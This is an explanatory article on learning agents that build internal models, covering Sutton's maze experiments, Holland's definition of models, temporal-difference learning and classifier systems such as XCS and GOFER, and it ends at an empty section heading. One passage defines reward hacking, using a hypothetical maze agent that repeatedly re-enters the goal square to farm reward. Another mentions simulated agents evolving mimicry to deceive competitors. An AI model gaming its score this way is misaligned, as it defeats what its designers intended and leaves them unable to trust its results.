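# Learning agents that build internal models and invent strategies their designers did not specify

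## What an internal model is, and what counts as an unspecified strategy

A learning agent is a program that observes an environment, acts on it and changes its behaviour with experience. Its designers usually give it a score to increase and a way to vary its actions, and training determines the rest. Since the 1970s such programs have learned to play backgammon and Go, fly simulated fighter aircraft, trade in artificial markets and solve problems written in ordinary language. Some acquire information that can be used to predict how their surroundings will change, which researchers call an internal model or a world model. Some also find strategies that nobody programmed into them. Both claims are hard to establish, partly because people use the words "model" and "unspecified" in several ways.

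### A maze that changed

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put several programs, called agents, into a simulated maze. At each time step, an agent knew which square it occupied and could move up, down, left or right. It earned a reward of 1 for entering the goal square and 0 for every other move. After each success, it went straight back to the start.

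A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, and at first these agents had no useful one. As rewards came in, each agent built up a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation, and its policy shifted towards moves with higher estimated reward. For each move it tried from a square, the agent also recorded where it ended up and what reward it earned. This record was its internal model. For every real move, the agent made ten imaginary ones, looking up the results in the record and correcting its value estimates as if the moves were real. Choosing actions by evaluating predicted results in this way is called planning, and it reduces the number of real moves an agent needs to learn a route. In a related maze, an agent without imaginary moves learned only one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal, while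 an agent that made a hundred imaginary moves per real one had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

Then Sutton changed the maze. After 1,000 time steps, when the agents usually knew the short path well, he blocked it and opened a longer one. Two of his three designs reliably found the detour after about 800 steps. The third also had a model but learned its values by a different method, and it received almost no further reward. In a second experiment, he let the agents learn a long path for 3,000 steps and then opened a short cut without closing the long path. Only one design found the short cut, because Sutton had added a bonus for moves that the agent had not tried for a long time. The other agents' models contained no short cut, so planning did not lead them to look for one. An agent can evidently have a model that is out of date or of little visible help.

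### Holland's definition of a model

The record in Sutton's maze had an entry for each square and move. Most environments are far too large for that, so a useful model has to leave things out. John Holland, the University of Michigan computer scientist best known for inventing genetic algorithms, worked with his co-authors in the book *Induction* to define what a model can leave out and still be correct. As Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain in a survey of his work, such a model sorts the states of the world into a smaller number of classes and has transition rules that lead from one class to another. Holland called this many-to-one mapping a homomorphism, and it is valid when the model's predictions match what the world does.

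In symbols, let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, let h(s) be the class to which s belongs, and let T′ be the model's own transition rule. The model is valid if, for every state and action,

h(T(s, a)) = T′(h(s), a).

The left side is the class the agent assigns to the world's next state. The right side is the class the model predicts from the agent's classification of the current state. If the model is valid, the two are equal.

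A British traffic light is a convenient example of a world with four states. It cycles through red, red with amber, green, then amber, and the only action is to wait. We can group the four states into two classes either by whether the amber lamp is lit or by whether the red lamp is lit.

| Light now | Light next | Amber lamp, now and next | Red lamp, now and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red with amber | off, on | on, on |
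| Red with amber | Green | on, off | on, off |
| Green | Amber | off, on | off, off |
| Amber | Red | on, off | off, on |

With the amber grouping, "off" always leads to "on" and "on" always leads to "off", so two rules predict the amber lamp perfectly, even though the model does not distinguish red from green. The red grouping fails because a lit red lamp sometimes stays lit and sometimes goes out, and no single rule from class to class can predict both outcomes.

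A model is valid if it predicts its own classes correctly, so a valid model can ignore everything that matters for reward. A driver would still rather know about the red lamp. In Holland's account, learners start with very general classes, such as "moving object" and "stationary object", and experience splits these into more useful ones, such as "insect" and "nest". This produces a default hierarchy of broad rules for ordinary cases and refinements for particular ones. The driver could keep the default that the red lamp stays as it is and add the exception that it changes whenever amber is lit. With only four states, adding this exception means telling them all apart again, but in a larger world a model built from defaults and exceptions can still leave out nearly all the detail.

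Forrest and Mitchell consider this family of theories the most elegant way they know to describe how well a model fits its environment. It is an ideal, though, because real environments involve chance and learned models are approximate. In practice, researchers ask how often the two sides of the equation agree, and in which situations. They also need to know what h is, which is far from obvious for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, though it is clear for a table of squares.

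### Tacit and explicit models

Holland thought that all adaptive systems, including bacteria, use internal models. *E. coli* swims in short runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it drifts towards food. This works only because of a regularity in the world, roughly that a direction which has been getting better will probably keep doing so. The bacterium has no map and compares no alternatives, but Holland counted its chemistry as a tacit model because it prescribes an action now based on an unstated prediction about what will follow. Evolution supplied this tacit model. An explicit model is an internal representation that an agent acquires in its own lifetime and can use to explore possible actions before taking one.

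A bacterium and a chess player differ both in where their information came from and in how they use it, but a learning program can fall in between. In a single training run, it may learn a reflex that depends on some regularity of its environment, yet never look ahead.

Current usage is even looser. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a plain policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model. If every policy counts, then every successful agent has a model, and saying that an agent has one tells us almost nothing. Under the stricter definition, whether an agent has a model is a factual question, because it depends on whether the agent contains information that predicts how the environment changes,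 including in response to the agent's own actions.

### What designers specify, and three senses of "unspecified"

Designers choose what an agent can observe, which actions it can take, how they will score it and how its behaviour can vary. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) describes agents with detectors that turn facts about the environment into signals, effectors that turn signals into actions, and "reservoirs" that stand for needs such as food and shelter. The reservoirs drain at a constant rate, and certain actions in the right places refill them. An agent's score is how efficiently it keeps them full. Holland did not have to write the rules that connect detectors to effectors. He described these rules as tentative hypotheses about the environment, which later events strengthen or weaken.

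Designers vary in how much they leave for the agent to learn. Sutton gave his agents no map of the maze. In his two more successful designs, the model started with the assumption that any untried move would earn nothing and leave the agent where it was, and experience then corrected that assumption. Some designers give the agent the rules of a game, while others include no component for prediction. The value of an agent's discovery as evidence depends heavily on how much of it the designer supplied.

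It also depends on what "unspecified" means. In the weakest sense, a strategy is unspecified if nobody wrote it down. The detour in Sutton's maze qualifies because the program did not contain it, and researchers often call such behaviour emergent. But Sutton had opened that path himself and was waiting to see whether the agents would take it.

A stronger claim is that the designers did not foresee the strategy. This claim is partly about people, and the evidence for it is usually their own testimony. Forrest and Mitchell describe Echo, a simulated ecology that Holland and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, in which agents evolved external markers, or tags, and preferences that governed how they dealt with one another. The agents sometimes developed mimicry, which nobody had programmed, and used it to deceive competitors. But a strategy that surprises a programmer may be familiar to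 an expert in the field, and a biologist who heard that the agents could evolve visible markers might well have predicted mimicry.

Finally, the designers may not have wanted the strategy. Suppose Sutton had not sent his agents back to the start after each success. An agent could then have stepped off the goal square and on again, collecting a reward every second move instead of crossing the maze. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A strategy can be unspecified in one of the three senses but not another. An engineer may foresee an exploit but fail to prevent it, and a strategy nobody foresaw may be one the designers are happy with.

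### Two ways of learning from a score

Learning agents use a score to find a strategy in two main ways. One is selection among varied candidates. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, tries each one, copies the higher-scoring ones and varies the copies by recombination (mixing parts of two parents) and mutation. It needs only a total score for each candidate, so it is easy to apply when nobody knows which moments in a long run mattered. But because it ignores individual moments, a winning candidate keeps all its behaviors, including bad ones that never came into play.

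The other way is to adjust a single learner, as it goes along, according to the rewards it receives. This is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and its central device is the temporal-difference update. When an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it corrects its estimate V(s) of the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the agent's old estimate for s and its new estimate after one more step.

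Take a maze agent that values its current square at 0.50 and moves to a square it values at 0.80, with no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The error is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 0.522. It rose although nothing good had happened yet, because the agent had reached a place that it already rated highly. Over many trips the value of the goal spreads backwards along the paths that lead to it. (Holland's bucket brigade, the credit scheme in his classifier systems, works on similar lines.)

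To choose a move from the values of states, an agent must also know which state each move leads to. If it gets this from a model, its learning is model-based. Alternatively, it can store a value for each action in each state and take the action with the highest value, without predicting what its surroundings will do next. This is model-free learning, and the best-known method is Q-learning. Sutton's more successful agents applied the Q-learning update to both real and imaginary moves, so the system was model-based even though the update rule was model-free.

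"Model-free" describes what the designers built, but a large network trained by a model-free method may still learn predictive information because it helps the network earn reward. Nobody can tell from the training code alone whether this has happened.

### Testing for an internal model

Theorists have sought mathematical proofs that idealised agents have internal models. Without such a proof, evidence that an agent has an internal model has to come from its behaviour or its internal workings.

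Psychologists developed the behavioural tests on rats, and *Anticipations Control Behavior* (Butz and Hoffmann, 2002) reviews the main ones. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let two groups of rats explore a maze, with food at the end for only one group. When the second group also got food, those rats began to move towards the end faster, as if they had already learned the layout without a reward, which is called latent learning. Such experiments drew much criticism, and Butz and Hoffmann give more weight to a later design, outcome devaluation.

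In a 1985 experiment by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla, rats learned two actions with different results, for example pressing a lever that delivered food pellets and pulling a chain that delivered sugar solution. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with mild nausea. When the rats could choose again, with neither device delivering food, they preferred the action that had led to the other food. In a 1990 follow-up, the lever gave pellets and the chain gave sugar during a noise, and the two were reversed during a light. After the experimenters paired the sugar with nausea, the rats pressed the lever in the noise and pulled the chain in the light. They had felt sick while neither pressing nor pulling, so the nausea could not have weakened a stored habit of doing either. A dislike of the noise or the light would not explain the result either, because sugar had come with both. The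 rats must have known which action led to which food under each signal, and combined that with what they had since learned about the food.

The same logic applies to programs, with some care. Recovery after a change is weak evidence of a model if the agent has time to relearn by trial and error, and 800 steps is a long time in a small maze. The evidence is stronger if the agent acts correctly before it has had any chance to learn the answer directly. This is hard to arrange for an agent trained on millions of varied situations, because what looks like foresight may be practice. Failure is also ambiguous, since Sutton's third design had a model all along and still stopped getting rewards when he blocked the path.

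A probe is a simple predictor trained to read some fact from a network's recorded internal activity, such as where an object will be several moves later. If the probe succeeds on new situations, the information is present in a readable form, though the agent may not use it. An elaborate probe may also compute the answer from raw observations that merely pass through the network, so researchers keep probes simple and run the same probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network, for comparison. When a probe fails, the information may be absent or stored in a form the probe cannot read.

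To test whether an agent uses information it stores internally, a researcher can change the internal activity and watch what the agent does. In Sutton's maze, the researcher could simply mark an open square as blocked in the agent's record, leave the maze itself unchanged, and see whether the agent plans a way round the nonexistent obstacle. With a neural network, the researcher must first find the right activity to change, usually with a probe. A clumsy edit can put the network into a state that never arises in normal operation, and its behaviour may then change because the edit broke something. The result is much more convincing when the agent switches to the particular action that would make sense if the edited information were true.

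## Classifier systems: learning rules by credit and selection

John Holland's classifier systems combine the two ways of learning from a score. A classifier is an if-then rule with numbers recording how useful or accurate it has been, and a classifier system holds a population of them. The system adjusts the numbers as rewards arrive, and a genetic algorithm periodically breeds new rules from the better ones. Holland proposed the scheme in 1976. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces it from the first working program in 1978, through a long period of disappointing results, to a 1995 redesign on which most later systems build.

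### Rules and messages

A classifier system receives its observations as strings of binary digits. For a simple robot with three sensors, 101 might mean that there is a wall ahead, no wall to the left and a light above. The condition of a rule is a string of the same length made up of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. The condition 1#1 ignores the second sensor, so it matches both 101 and 111. A rule's specificity is the fraction of symbols in its condition other than #, which for 1#1 is two thirds. Each # doubles the number of observations that a rule matches, so the system can sort the states of the world into broader or narrower classes, as Holland's definition of a model requires.

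In the design Holland published in 1980, which became standard, each cycle begins when the sensors put the current observation on a message list. This list is the system's short-term memory and can also hold messages from the previous cycle. The system compares all its rules with the list, and those that match bid in an auction. It then randomly selects one rule to act on the world, with higher bids having better chances, and makes further draws to select rules that post messages for the next cycle.

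Messages carry information from one moment to the next. A rule that fires as the robot passes a junction can post a message, and a second rule that requires this message can make the robot turn a step later, when its sensors no longer show the junction. A # in the second half of a rule copies the input's digit at that position. Given the input 101, the rule "if 1#1, then 0#0" produces 000, and given 111 it produces 010. Such rules can in principle carry out any computation, according to Bull and Kovacs in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, but that left open whether a system could learn the right ones.

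### CS-1 and its two mazes

Holland and Judith Reitman built the first classifier system, Cognitive System Level One (CS-1), in 1978. They tested it in a maze with seven locations, two actions and two types of reward. CS-1 always started in the middle and had to keep going left or right until it reached an end. The correct direction depended on an internal value.

At each step, CS-1 found the rules that matched its observation, its message list and its last action. It ranked them by a formula based on their specificity and predicted reward, and drew its response from the top ten. It also listed every rule that had acted since the last reward. When the next reward came, CS-1 sharply cut the predictions of rules that had overestimated it and maintained or raised the others. After every ten rewards, the genetic algorithm chose two parents, favouring rules that predicted high reward, and replaced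 an old rule with one of their offspring. A rule's age halved whenever it acted, so rules that rarely acted grew old and were replaced. This favoured general rules, because a very specific rule seldom matches anything.

After CS-1 learned the maze, Holland and Reitman moved it to a larger one, which it learned faster than a system with no experience. Bull looked at the input patterns and found that a good general rule for the small maze needed only minor changes to become a good rule for the large one, which makes the faster learning less surprising. The best solution was a pair of rules, one for all the locations on the left and one for all those on the right, but the genetic algorithm tended to fill the population with copies of a single rule. Holland and Reitman also helped CS-1 by running the algorithm separately for each action, which kept both rules in the population.

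Nobody wrote those two rules, but anyone looking at the maze could have, so they are unspecified only in the weakest sense. CS-1 also had no internal model in the strict sense, because its rules predicted rewards but not the next location. Holland and Reitman ended their paper by proposing "cognitive maps" that would let a later system explore the consequences of actions before taking them. Other researchers eventually built classifier systems of this kind, with rules that predict the effects of actions.

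### The bucket brigade

CS-1 had to remember every rule that had acted since the last reward. For the 1980 design, Holland devised a credit scheme that remembers only the winners of the previous step, and he named it the bucket brigade after the lines of people who pass water along to a fire. He thought of the rules as traders in a supply chain. Each has a single number, its strength, which works like capital, and it pays for the right to act. The bid of a rule C at time t is

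Bid(C, t) = β · specificity(C) · strength(C, t),

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. A winning rule hands its bid to the rules that won on the previous step, since they brought about the situation in which it could act. Any reward from the environment goes to the rule that has just acted.

Suppose three rules A, B and C always fire in that order, and a reward of 50 follows C. Each starts with a strength of 100 and has a specificity of 1, and β is 0.1, so each bids a tenth of its strength. On the first pass, each rule gives its bid of 10 to whatever came before it. A and B each receive 10 from the rule after them, so their strength stays at 100, while C receives the reward of 50 and rises to 140. On the second pass, C bids 14, so B gives 10, receives 14 and rises to 104. On the third pass, B bids 10.4, so A gains strength for the first time and rises to 100.4.

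| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 pass | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After 2 passes | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After 3 passes | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| After 10 passes | 128.1 | 205.6 | 360.5 |
| After 50 passes | 455.3 | 486.5 | 497.9 |

C's strength stops growing at 500, where the tenth it gives up on each pass equals the 50 it earns. B then receives 50 on each pass, so its strength also tends to 500, and so does A's. A rule that never earns a reward directly can therefore gain strength by setting up the rules that do.

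The bucket brigade's update is nearly the temporal-difference update, with strength in place of value and β in place of α. Over one pass, rule B's strength changes by β times C's strength minus its own. Bull and Kovacs class Holland's scheme as a form of TD(0), the basic temporal-difference method. However, the bucket brigade attaches its estimates to rules, each of which may cover many states, and it has no discount, equivalent to γ = 1.

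Without a discount, the rules in a chain of thirty would also tend to strengths of 500, so nothing favours a short route to food over a long one. Stewart Wilson, who simulated simple animals to study intelligence, ran into this problem in 1985 and at first had each rule estimate its distance from the reward. In a later system he multiplied each payment by a discount. With a discount of 0.9, the three rules above would tend to 405, 450 and 500. The table also shows that credit moves back only one rule per pass, so the first rule in a chain of thirty would gain nothing until the thirtieth pass.

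A classifier system can make poor choices even when its rules' strengths are correct. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* simulates a system devised by Brian Arthur and Carl Simon with two rules, one for each arm of a gambling machine. Each rule's strength is the average payoff of its arm, and the system chooses each rule with probability proportional to its strength. When the arms paid 3 and 1 on average, the system chose the better arm 75 per cent of the time and never improved on that. It earned about 2.5 a turn when it could have earned 3.

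### New rules and default hierarchies

Credit can only rank the rules a system already has. The genetic algorithm creates new ones by picking two parents, with probability proportional to strength, and copying them. Crossover cuts both copies at the same random point and swaps everything after it. If the parents are 000:000 and 111:111, with the condition before the colon and the action after it, a cut after the second symbol gives 001:111 and 110:000. Mutation changes an occasional symbol, perhaps one in a hundred, to one of the other two. The offspring then replace two existing rules, usually weak ones.

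Holland hoped that credit and selection together would build his default hierarchies of broad rules and exceptions. A system might first discover "if 1##, turn left", which is usually right, and later add "if 1#1, turn right" for the cases where the first rule is wrong. The system could then improve gradually, with fewer rules than it would need to describe every case separately. New rules would also leave existing knowledge intact, because they would have little influence in situations where strong rules already worked well.

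The bid formula includes specificity so that exceptions can outbid defaults, but this advantage can disappear as the rules' strengths change. At equal strength, the exception here bids twice as much as the default, because it specifies two symbols out of three and the default only one. Suppose each rule gains 50 whenever it acts correctly, and the exception prevents all of the default's mistakes. With β at 0.1, the default gives up a thirtieth of its strength each time it acts, so its strength grows to 1,500. The exception gives up a fifteenth, so its strength stops at 750. Both now bid 50, and the exception no longer outbids the default in the cases it was meant to handle. The default begins to win some of those cases, makes mistakes and loses strength again.

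In practice, researchers found default hierarchies hard to form and maintain. Bull and Kovacs attribute this to the way rules evolve in response to each other, and report that interest had waned by the early 1990s.

### Why strong rules could be bad rules

A more general defect of strength was that it could favor an over-general rule over a correct one. In an example with two equally common situations, X and Y, turning left brings a reward of 1,000 in X and nothing in Y, where turning right brings 300. A rule that always turns left receives 500 on average, while the correct rule for Y, "turn right", receives 300. If strength alone determines which rule is used, the over-general rule wins in Y, where it receives nothing, and it also produces more offspring. In a mathematical model that Bull and Kovacs describe, such a rule can drive the correct one to extinction unless similar rules have to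 share their rewards.

In 1989, Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendón studied a related problem using all eighteen rules that have two-symbol conditions and one-digit actions. They calculated how an ordinary genetic algorithm would handle these rules on three simple logical tasks. The algorithm never kept a complete set of rules, because it converged on those with the highest reward. When similar rules had to share rewards, complete sets survived on two tasks, but on the third, crossover between useful rules kept producing useless ones. Preventing dissimilar rules from mating helped on the third task but made the results worse on one of the others.

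Long chains of rules were fragile too. In 1991, Stephanie Forrest and John Miller treated the rules as a network, with a link wherever one rule's message satisfied another's condition. Chains sustained themselves, and the system kept up suitable internal activity, only when the rules were neither too general nor too specific. Another group found that new rules could badly disrupt a working system for a time unless it carefully balanced trying them with using established ones. A chain works only if every rule in it survives, but the genetic algorithm keeps replacing rules one at a time.

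In 1994 Wilson responded with a simpler "zeroth-level" system, ZCS, which has no message list or bids. It groups the matching rules by action and treats all the rules for the chosen action as a unit, which receives discounted credit from the unit chosen at the next step. ZCS performed well but not optimally. Later work showed that it can solve several standard test problems optimally, though it is unusually sensitive to its settings.

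### XCS: fitness from accuracy

A year later Wilson introduced XCS, which replaced strength with separate measures for choosing actions and selecting parents. Each rule has a prediction of the payoff that will follow if the system takes the rule's action, and the system uses these predictions to choose what to do. The genetic algorithm selects parents by how accurate their predictions are, so a rule that reliably predicts a payoff of zero can be as fit as one that reliably predicts 1,000.

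At each step, XCS finds the matching rules and, for each action they propose, averages their predictions, weighted by fitness. During learning it commonly takes the action with the highest average half the time and a random action the other half. The rules that proposed the chosen action form the action set. XCS then computes a payoff P, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the best prediction for the next situation, as in Q-learning, and updates each rule in the action set. First it adjusts the rule's estimate ε of its own error, then its prediction:

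ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

It converts the error into an accuracy κ. If ε is below a tolerance ε₀, κ is 1. Otherwise

κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν,

where α and ν are constants that control how quickly accuracy falls as the error grows. Finally, XCS divides κ by the sum of the accuracies in the action set to get a relative accuracy κ′, and moves the rule's fitness F towards it:

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

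(A rule's first few fitness updates use a plain average instead. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, trace three successive versions of the accuracy function, and this is the later power-law form.)

In the example with situations X and Y, the rule that always turns left predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time. Suppose the population also contains the rule "in Y, turn left", which correctly predicts 0. With α = 0.1, ε₀ = 10 and ν = 2, the accurate rule has κ = 1, and the over-general rule has κ = 0.1 × (10/500)² = 0.00004. The accurate rule therefore gets almost all the fitness. XCS predicts a payoff of about 0.02 for turning left in Y and 300 for turning right, so it turns right when it chooses the action with the higher predicted payoff.

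XCS thus needs accurate rules about bad actions as well as good ones, and it is designed to build a complete map from situations and actions to payoffs. This map is a value function spread over a population of rules, but it is not an internal model as defined earlier, since no rule predicts the next situation. XCS also lacked the memory that the message list had provided, though Wilson and Pier Luca Lanzi later added an internal register and showed that XCS could then solve some mazes in which different places look the same.

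Lanzi points out that relative accuracy has its own weakness. If only one rule applies in some situation, its relative accuracy there is 1, however poor its predictions are. The rule that always turns left would keep a high fitness in Y, and could reproduce, until a better rule for turning left appeared.

### Why XCS finds general rules

Wilson borrowed another change from GOFER, an earlier classifier system by Lashon Booker. XCS chooses parents only from rules that apply in the current situation. At first it chose them from all the matching rules, and from 1998 it chose them only from the action set. This avoids crossing rules that deal with unrelated parts of the problem. But when the population is full, XCS deletes rules from the whole population. Wilson called the consequence of this combination the generalization hypothesis.

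The multiplexer, a standard test problem, shows how general rules displace equally accurate specific ones. In the six-digit version, the first two digits are an address that points to one of the other four, and the correct answer is the digit it points to. The address 01 points to the second of the four, so the rule "if 01#1##, answer 1" is always right. "If 01#10#, answer 1" is also always right, but it matches only four inputs, while the first rule matches eight. Because the rules are equally accurate, they gain equal fitness whenever they appear in the same action set. But the general rule appears in twice as many action sets, so it has more chances to reproduce, and deletion does not compensate for the specific rule's rarer appearances. Copies of the general rule therefore gradually displace the specific one. A rule with one more wildcard, such as "if 01####, answer 1", would be wrong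 half the time and would lose its fitness.

XCS should therefore settle on rules that are as general as they can be without becoming inaccurate, although nothing in the program rewards generality directly. In *Toward a Theory of Generalization and Learning in XCS* (2004), Martin Butz and his colleagues turned this argument into equations. If s([P]) is the average specificity of a randomly generated population, they estimated the average specificity of an action set as

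s([A]) = s([P]) / (2 − s([P])).

Parents tend to be more general than the population as a whole because a # always matches, while a 0 or 1 matches a random digit only half the time. If half the symbols in the population are specific, the symbols that match at a given position are half of those (0.25 of the total) and all the wildcards (0.5). Specific symbols therefore make up 0.25/0.75, or a third, of the matching symbols, which agrees with the formula (0.5/1.5 = 0.33).

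Mutation pushes the other way when rules are very general, because changing a # always makes a rule more specific. Adding its effect gives what Butz and colleagues called the specificity equation:

s([P(t+1)]) = s([P(t)]) + f · 2(s([A]) + δ − s([P(t)])) / N.

Here N is the population size, f is how often the genetic algorithm runs per step, and 2 is the number of offspring per run. δ is the average change in specificity due to mutation, equal to 0.5μ(2 − 3s) for parents of specificity s and a mutation rate μ per symbol. With μ = 0.04 and a population specificity of 0.5, the parents average 0.33 and mutation adds 0.02, so the offspring average about 0.35 and lower the population's average. Specificity stops falling when the offspring's average equals the population's, which by this equation happens at about 0.08. If selection cannot favor any rules for their accuracy, the population should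 therefore end up with more than nine wildcards in every ten symbols.

Butz and colleagues found that the equation predicted the resulting specificity well in several simple settings, including random Boolean functions, where the answers follow no pattern that rules could exploit. Generality is an emergent property here because it arises from how often rules meet the conditions for breeding and deletion. Researchers had explained this effect verbally before they predicted it quantitatively.

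Researchers in the same line of work also studied when XCS would succeed at a task. Its first rules must be general enough to cover every input between them, but specific enough that some are more accurate than others, because selection depends on those differences. These demands can conflict. Butz worked out how large a population must be to meet both demands and to let good rules reproduce and survive. He used this in 2006 to show that XCS can learn a sub-class of k-DNF problems. A k-DNF problem is a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes if at least one of several conditions holds, each mentioning at most k digits. XCS learns this sub-class in the "probably approximately correct" sense: with high probability, it finds the solution in a time that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size.

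This guarantee holds only for a narrow class of problems in which each answer can be rewarded immediately. It does not extend to mazes, where the payoff for a rule depends on predictions that other rules are still learning. In their survey of the theory, Bull and Kovacs reported that classifier systems had none of the convergence proofs that existed for reinforcement learning with tables. One contributor to their volume had extended such a proof to a version of ZCS, but only with a fixed set of rules, so the proof does not cover the genetic algorithm.

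### Classifier systems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have applied classifier systems to many problems, including poker, gas pipelines, simulated fighter aircraft and artificial stock markets. Forrest and Mitchell note that other reinforcement learning methods are now more popular for practical decision and control problems. Part of the reason is probably that credit assignment and genetic search are each fairly well understood, but their interaction is much harder to analyse, and a designer has many settings to choose. There was also evidence that the rules represented values poorly. Booker compared a standard population of rules, with the genetic algorithm turned off, to tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the inputs. The rules approximated value functions much less well, but Booker found a different way of encoding them that was about as good as tile coding.

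The number of inputs is a more basic obstacle. If a task has n input variables and needs m subdivisions of each, a classifier system may need a rule for every combination, or mⁿ rules, which is a million for six variables with ten subdivisions each. Wildcards help if many variables are irrelevant, but much less if the right action depends on all of them together. A neural network can apply what it learns from one combination of inputs to many others, which let reinforcement learning handle board positions and images that would have needed an enormous number of separate rules.

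Recent research on classifier systems deals largely with classification and function approximation, in which the system learns to predict a number. Most of these systems replace strings of 0, 1 and # with conditions on real numbers, usually an interval for each variable, so that a rule covers a box in the space of inputs. Boxes are easy to read but fit diagonal or curved boundaries badly. Researchers have also tried ellipsoids, many-sided shapes, small neural networks and fuzzy conditions, which an input can satisfy to a degree. More flexible shapes do not always help, because they give the genetic algorithm more to search through. In one comparison of many-sided shapes, those with three corners gave the best results and those with fifteen the worst.

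Shiraishi, Hayamizu and Hashiyama (2023), in *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited*, let a genetic algorithm choose between sharp and fuzzy conditions. They worked with UCS, a version of XCS for tasks in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. An earlier fuzzy version had beaten the original on only 8 of 20 real data sets. In the new system, each rule has an extra digit for each variable that sets whether that part of the condition is sharp or fuzzy, and the genetic algorithm changes these digits along with the rest of the rule. The new system classified more accurately than systems that used only one kind of rule. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) continues this line of work, using a family of adjustable curves to vary the shape of the rules.

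For function approximation, the most widely studied system is XCSF, which Wilson introduced in 2002. Each of its rules contains a linear formula instead of a single predicted number, so the population fits a complicated curve with many short straight pieces. It can still need mⁿ rules for n variables with m subdivisions each. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators*, Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2026) avoid this by using a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from additions and functions of one variable. For example, xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which needs only sums, differences and squares. Their system learns a separate set of rules for each one-variable function. For six variables with ten subdivisions each, it needs 910 rules, while XCSF may need a million.

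In experiments by Shiraishi and colleagues, the new system was about as accurate as XCSF in many settings while using 2 to 40 per cent as many parameters. They also prove that the system can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, which they believe is the first such proof for any classifier system. Neural networks have had a comparable result since 1989. Both results show that a good approximation exists but don't guarantee that learning will find it.

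Much of the remaining interest in classifier systems comes from their readable rules. A classification study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) used the method partly because every prediction can be traced to particular rules and their conditions. A single decision is therefore easy to check, but the whole system is harder to understand, since many overlapping rules may contribute to one answer and their weights depend on one another. The 2026 system adds another difficulty because each of its rules concerns a single number that may itself be a sum of other rules' outputs. Shiraishi and colleagues therefore do not claim that it is easier to understand as a whole than XCSF, even though it has far fewer rules.

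## Classifier systems that predict the effects of actions

The rules in an ordinary classifier system gain strength only from reward, so the system can learn little until it finds some. *Classifier Systems that Learn Internal World Models* (Booker, 1988) compared such systems with stimulus-response psychology, which treated learning as the strengthening of rewarded responses. Stimulus-response psychologists had struggled to explain latent learning, such as rats learning the layout of a maze with no food in it, and Booker expected classifier systems to have the same difficulty. He proposed that a system should build a model of its environment and learn whenever the model proved inadequate, whether or not it received a reward.

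His precedent was Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. In Booker's account, Samuel had the program predict how its opponent would evaluate positions and improve its model when those predictions failed, rather than trying to divide the credit for a win among all the moves of a game.

### GOFER and its simulated animal

Booker's system, GOFER, controlled a simulated animal on a grid of hexagonal cells that wrapped round at the edges. Food and noxious objects each gave off a sixteen-digit signal, which weakened by 30 per cent with every step away from the object. Food signals began with ten 1s and noxious signals with ten 0s. The last six digits changed at random every time the animal sampled a signal. Booker wrote the routines for approaching, avoiding, exploring, eating and escaping, but the animal had to learn which signals to approach and which to avoid.

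GOFER had two populations of 200 rules. Rules in the first sorted signals into categories and posted messages about them, and rules in the second linked those messages to food or pain. When the animal touched an object, GOFER received only an indication of good or bad. It learned to produce the same internal response to the object's signal, much as a dog learns to salivate at a bell. It could then respond to objects at a distance. A rule's strength depended on how specifically it matched, how well it fitted the current goal and how much its messages influenced other rules. External reward counted only as a strong form of support.

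Booker trained five animals for 10,000 cycles each, keeping them fed and recording what they would have done. In the first attempt, the genetic algorithm ran every ten cycles and also whenever an animal touched something, about once in 19 cycles. Most runs therefore happened when the animal was touching nothing, often where it could sense both kinds of object at once. This favoured rules in the second population that matched both categories. Every food-seeking rule died out, and the animals produced the pain signal whatever they sensed. Booker then reduced the scheduled runs to one every 30 cycles, so that contact became the main trigger for new rules. Over the last 1,000 cycles these animals averaged one error in 25 cycles, and two of them made none.

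Booker let the animal with the most errors control its own movements in a harder world, with eight objects among 400 locations. An animal that explored at random there, and died if it went 100 steps without food, lasted about 191 steps. Booker ran the trained animal for over 700,000 cycles, and its average hunger was almost the same as that of an animal with hand-written rules. Its errors came in clusters. While it avoided noxious objects, its rules about them had no chance to reproduce and gradually disappeared, until a few painful encounters restored them.

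GOFER formed its own categories. One animal divided food into two categories according to the fifteenth digit, which was random. This was a correct way to recognise food, but it occasionally caused errors because the two groups of rules split the support that one group would have had. GOFER's model was limited because it linked objects to food or pain but had no rules predicting what a move would do. Booker called the achievement relatively modest. His failed first attempt suggests that GOFER relied heavily on reward, since it formed useful links only when contact with food and noxious objects drove most of the rule discovery.

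### CFSC2 and internal chains of rules

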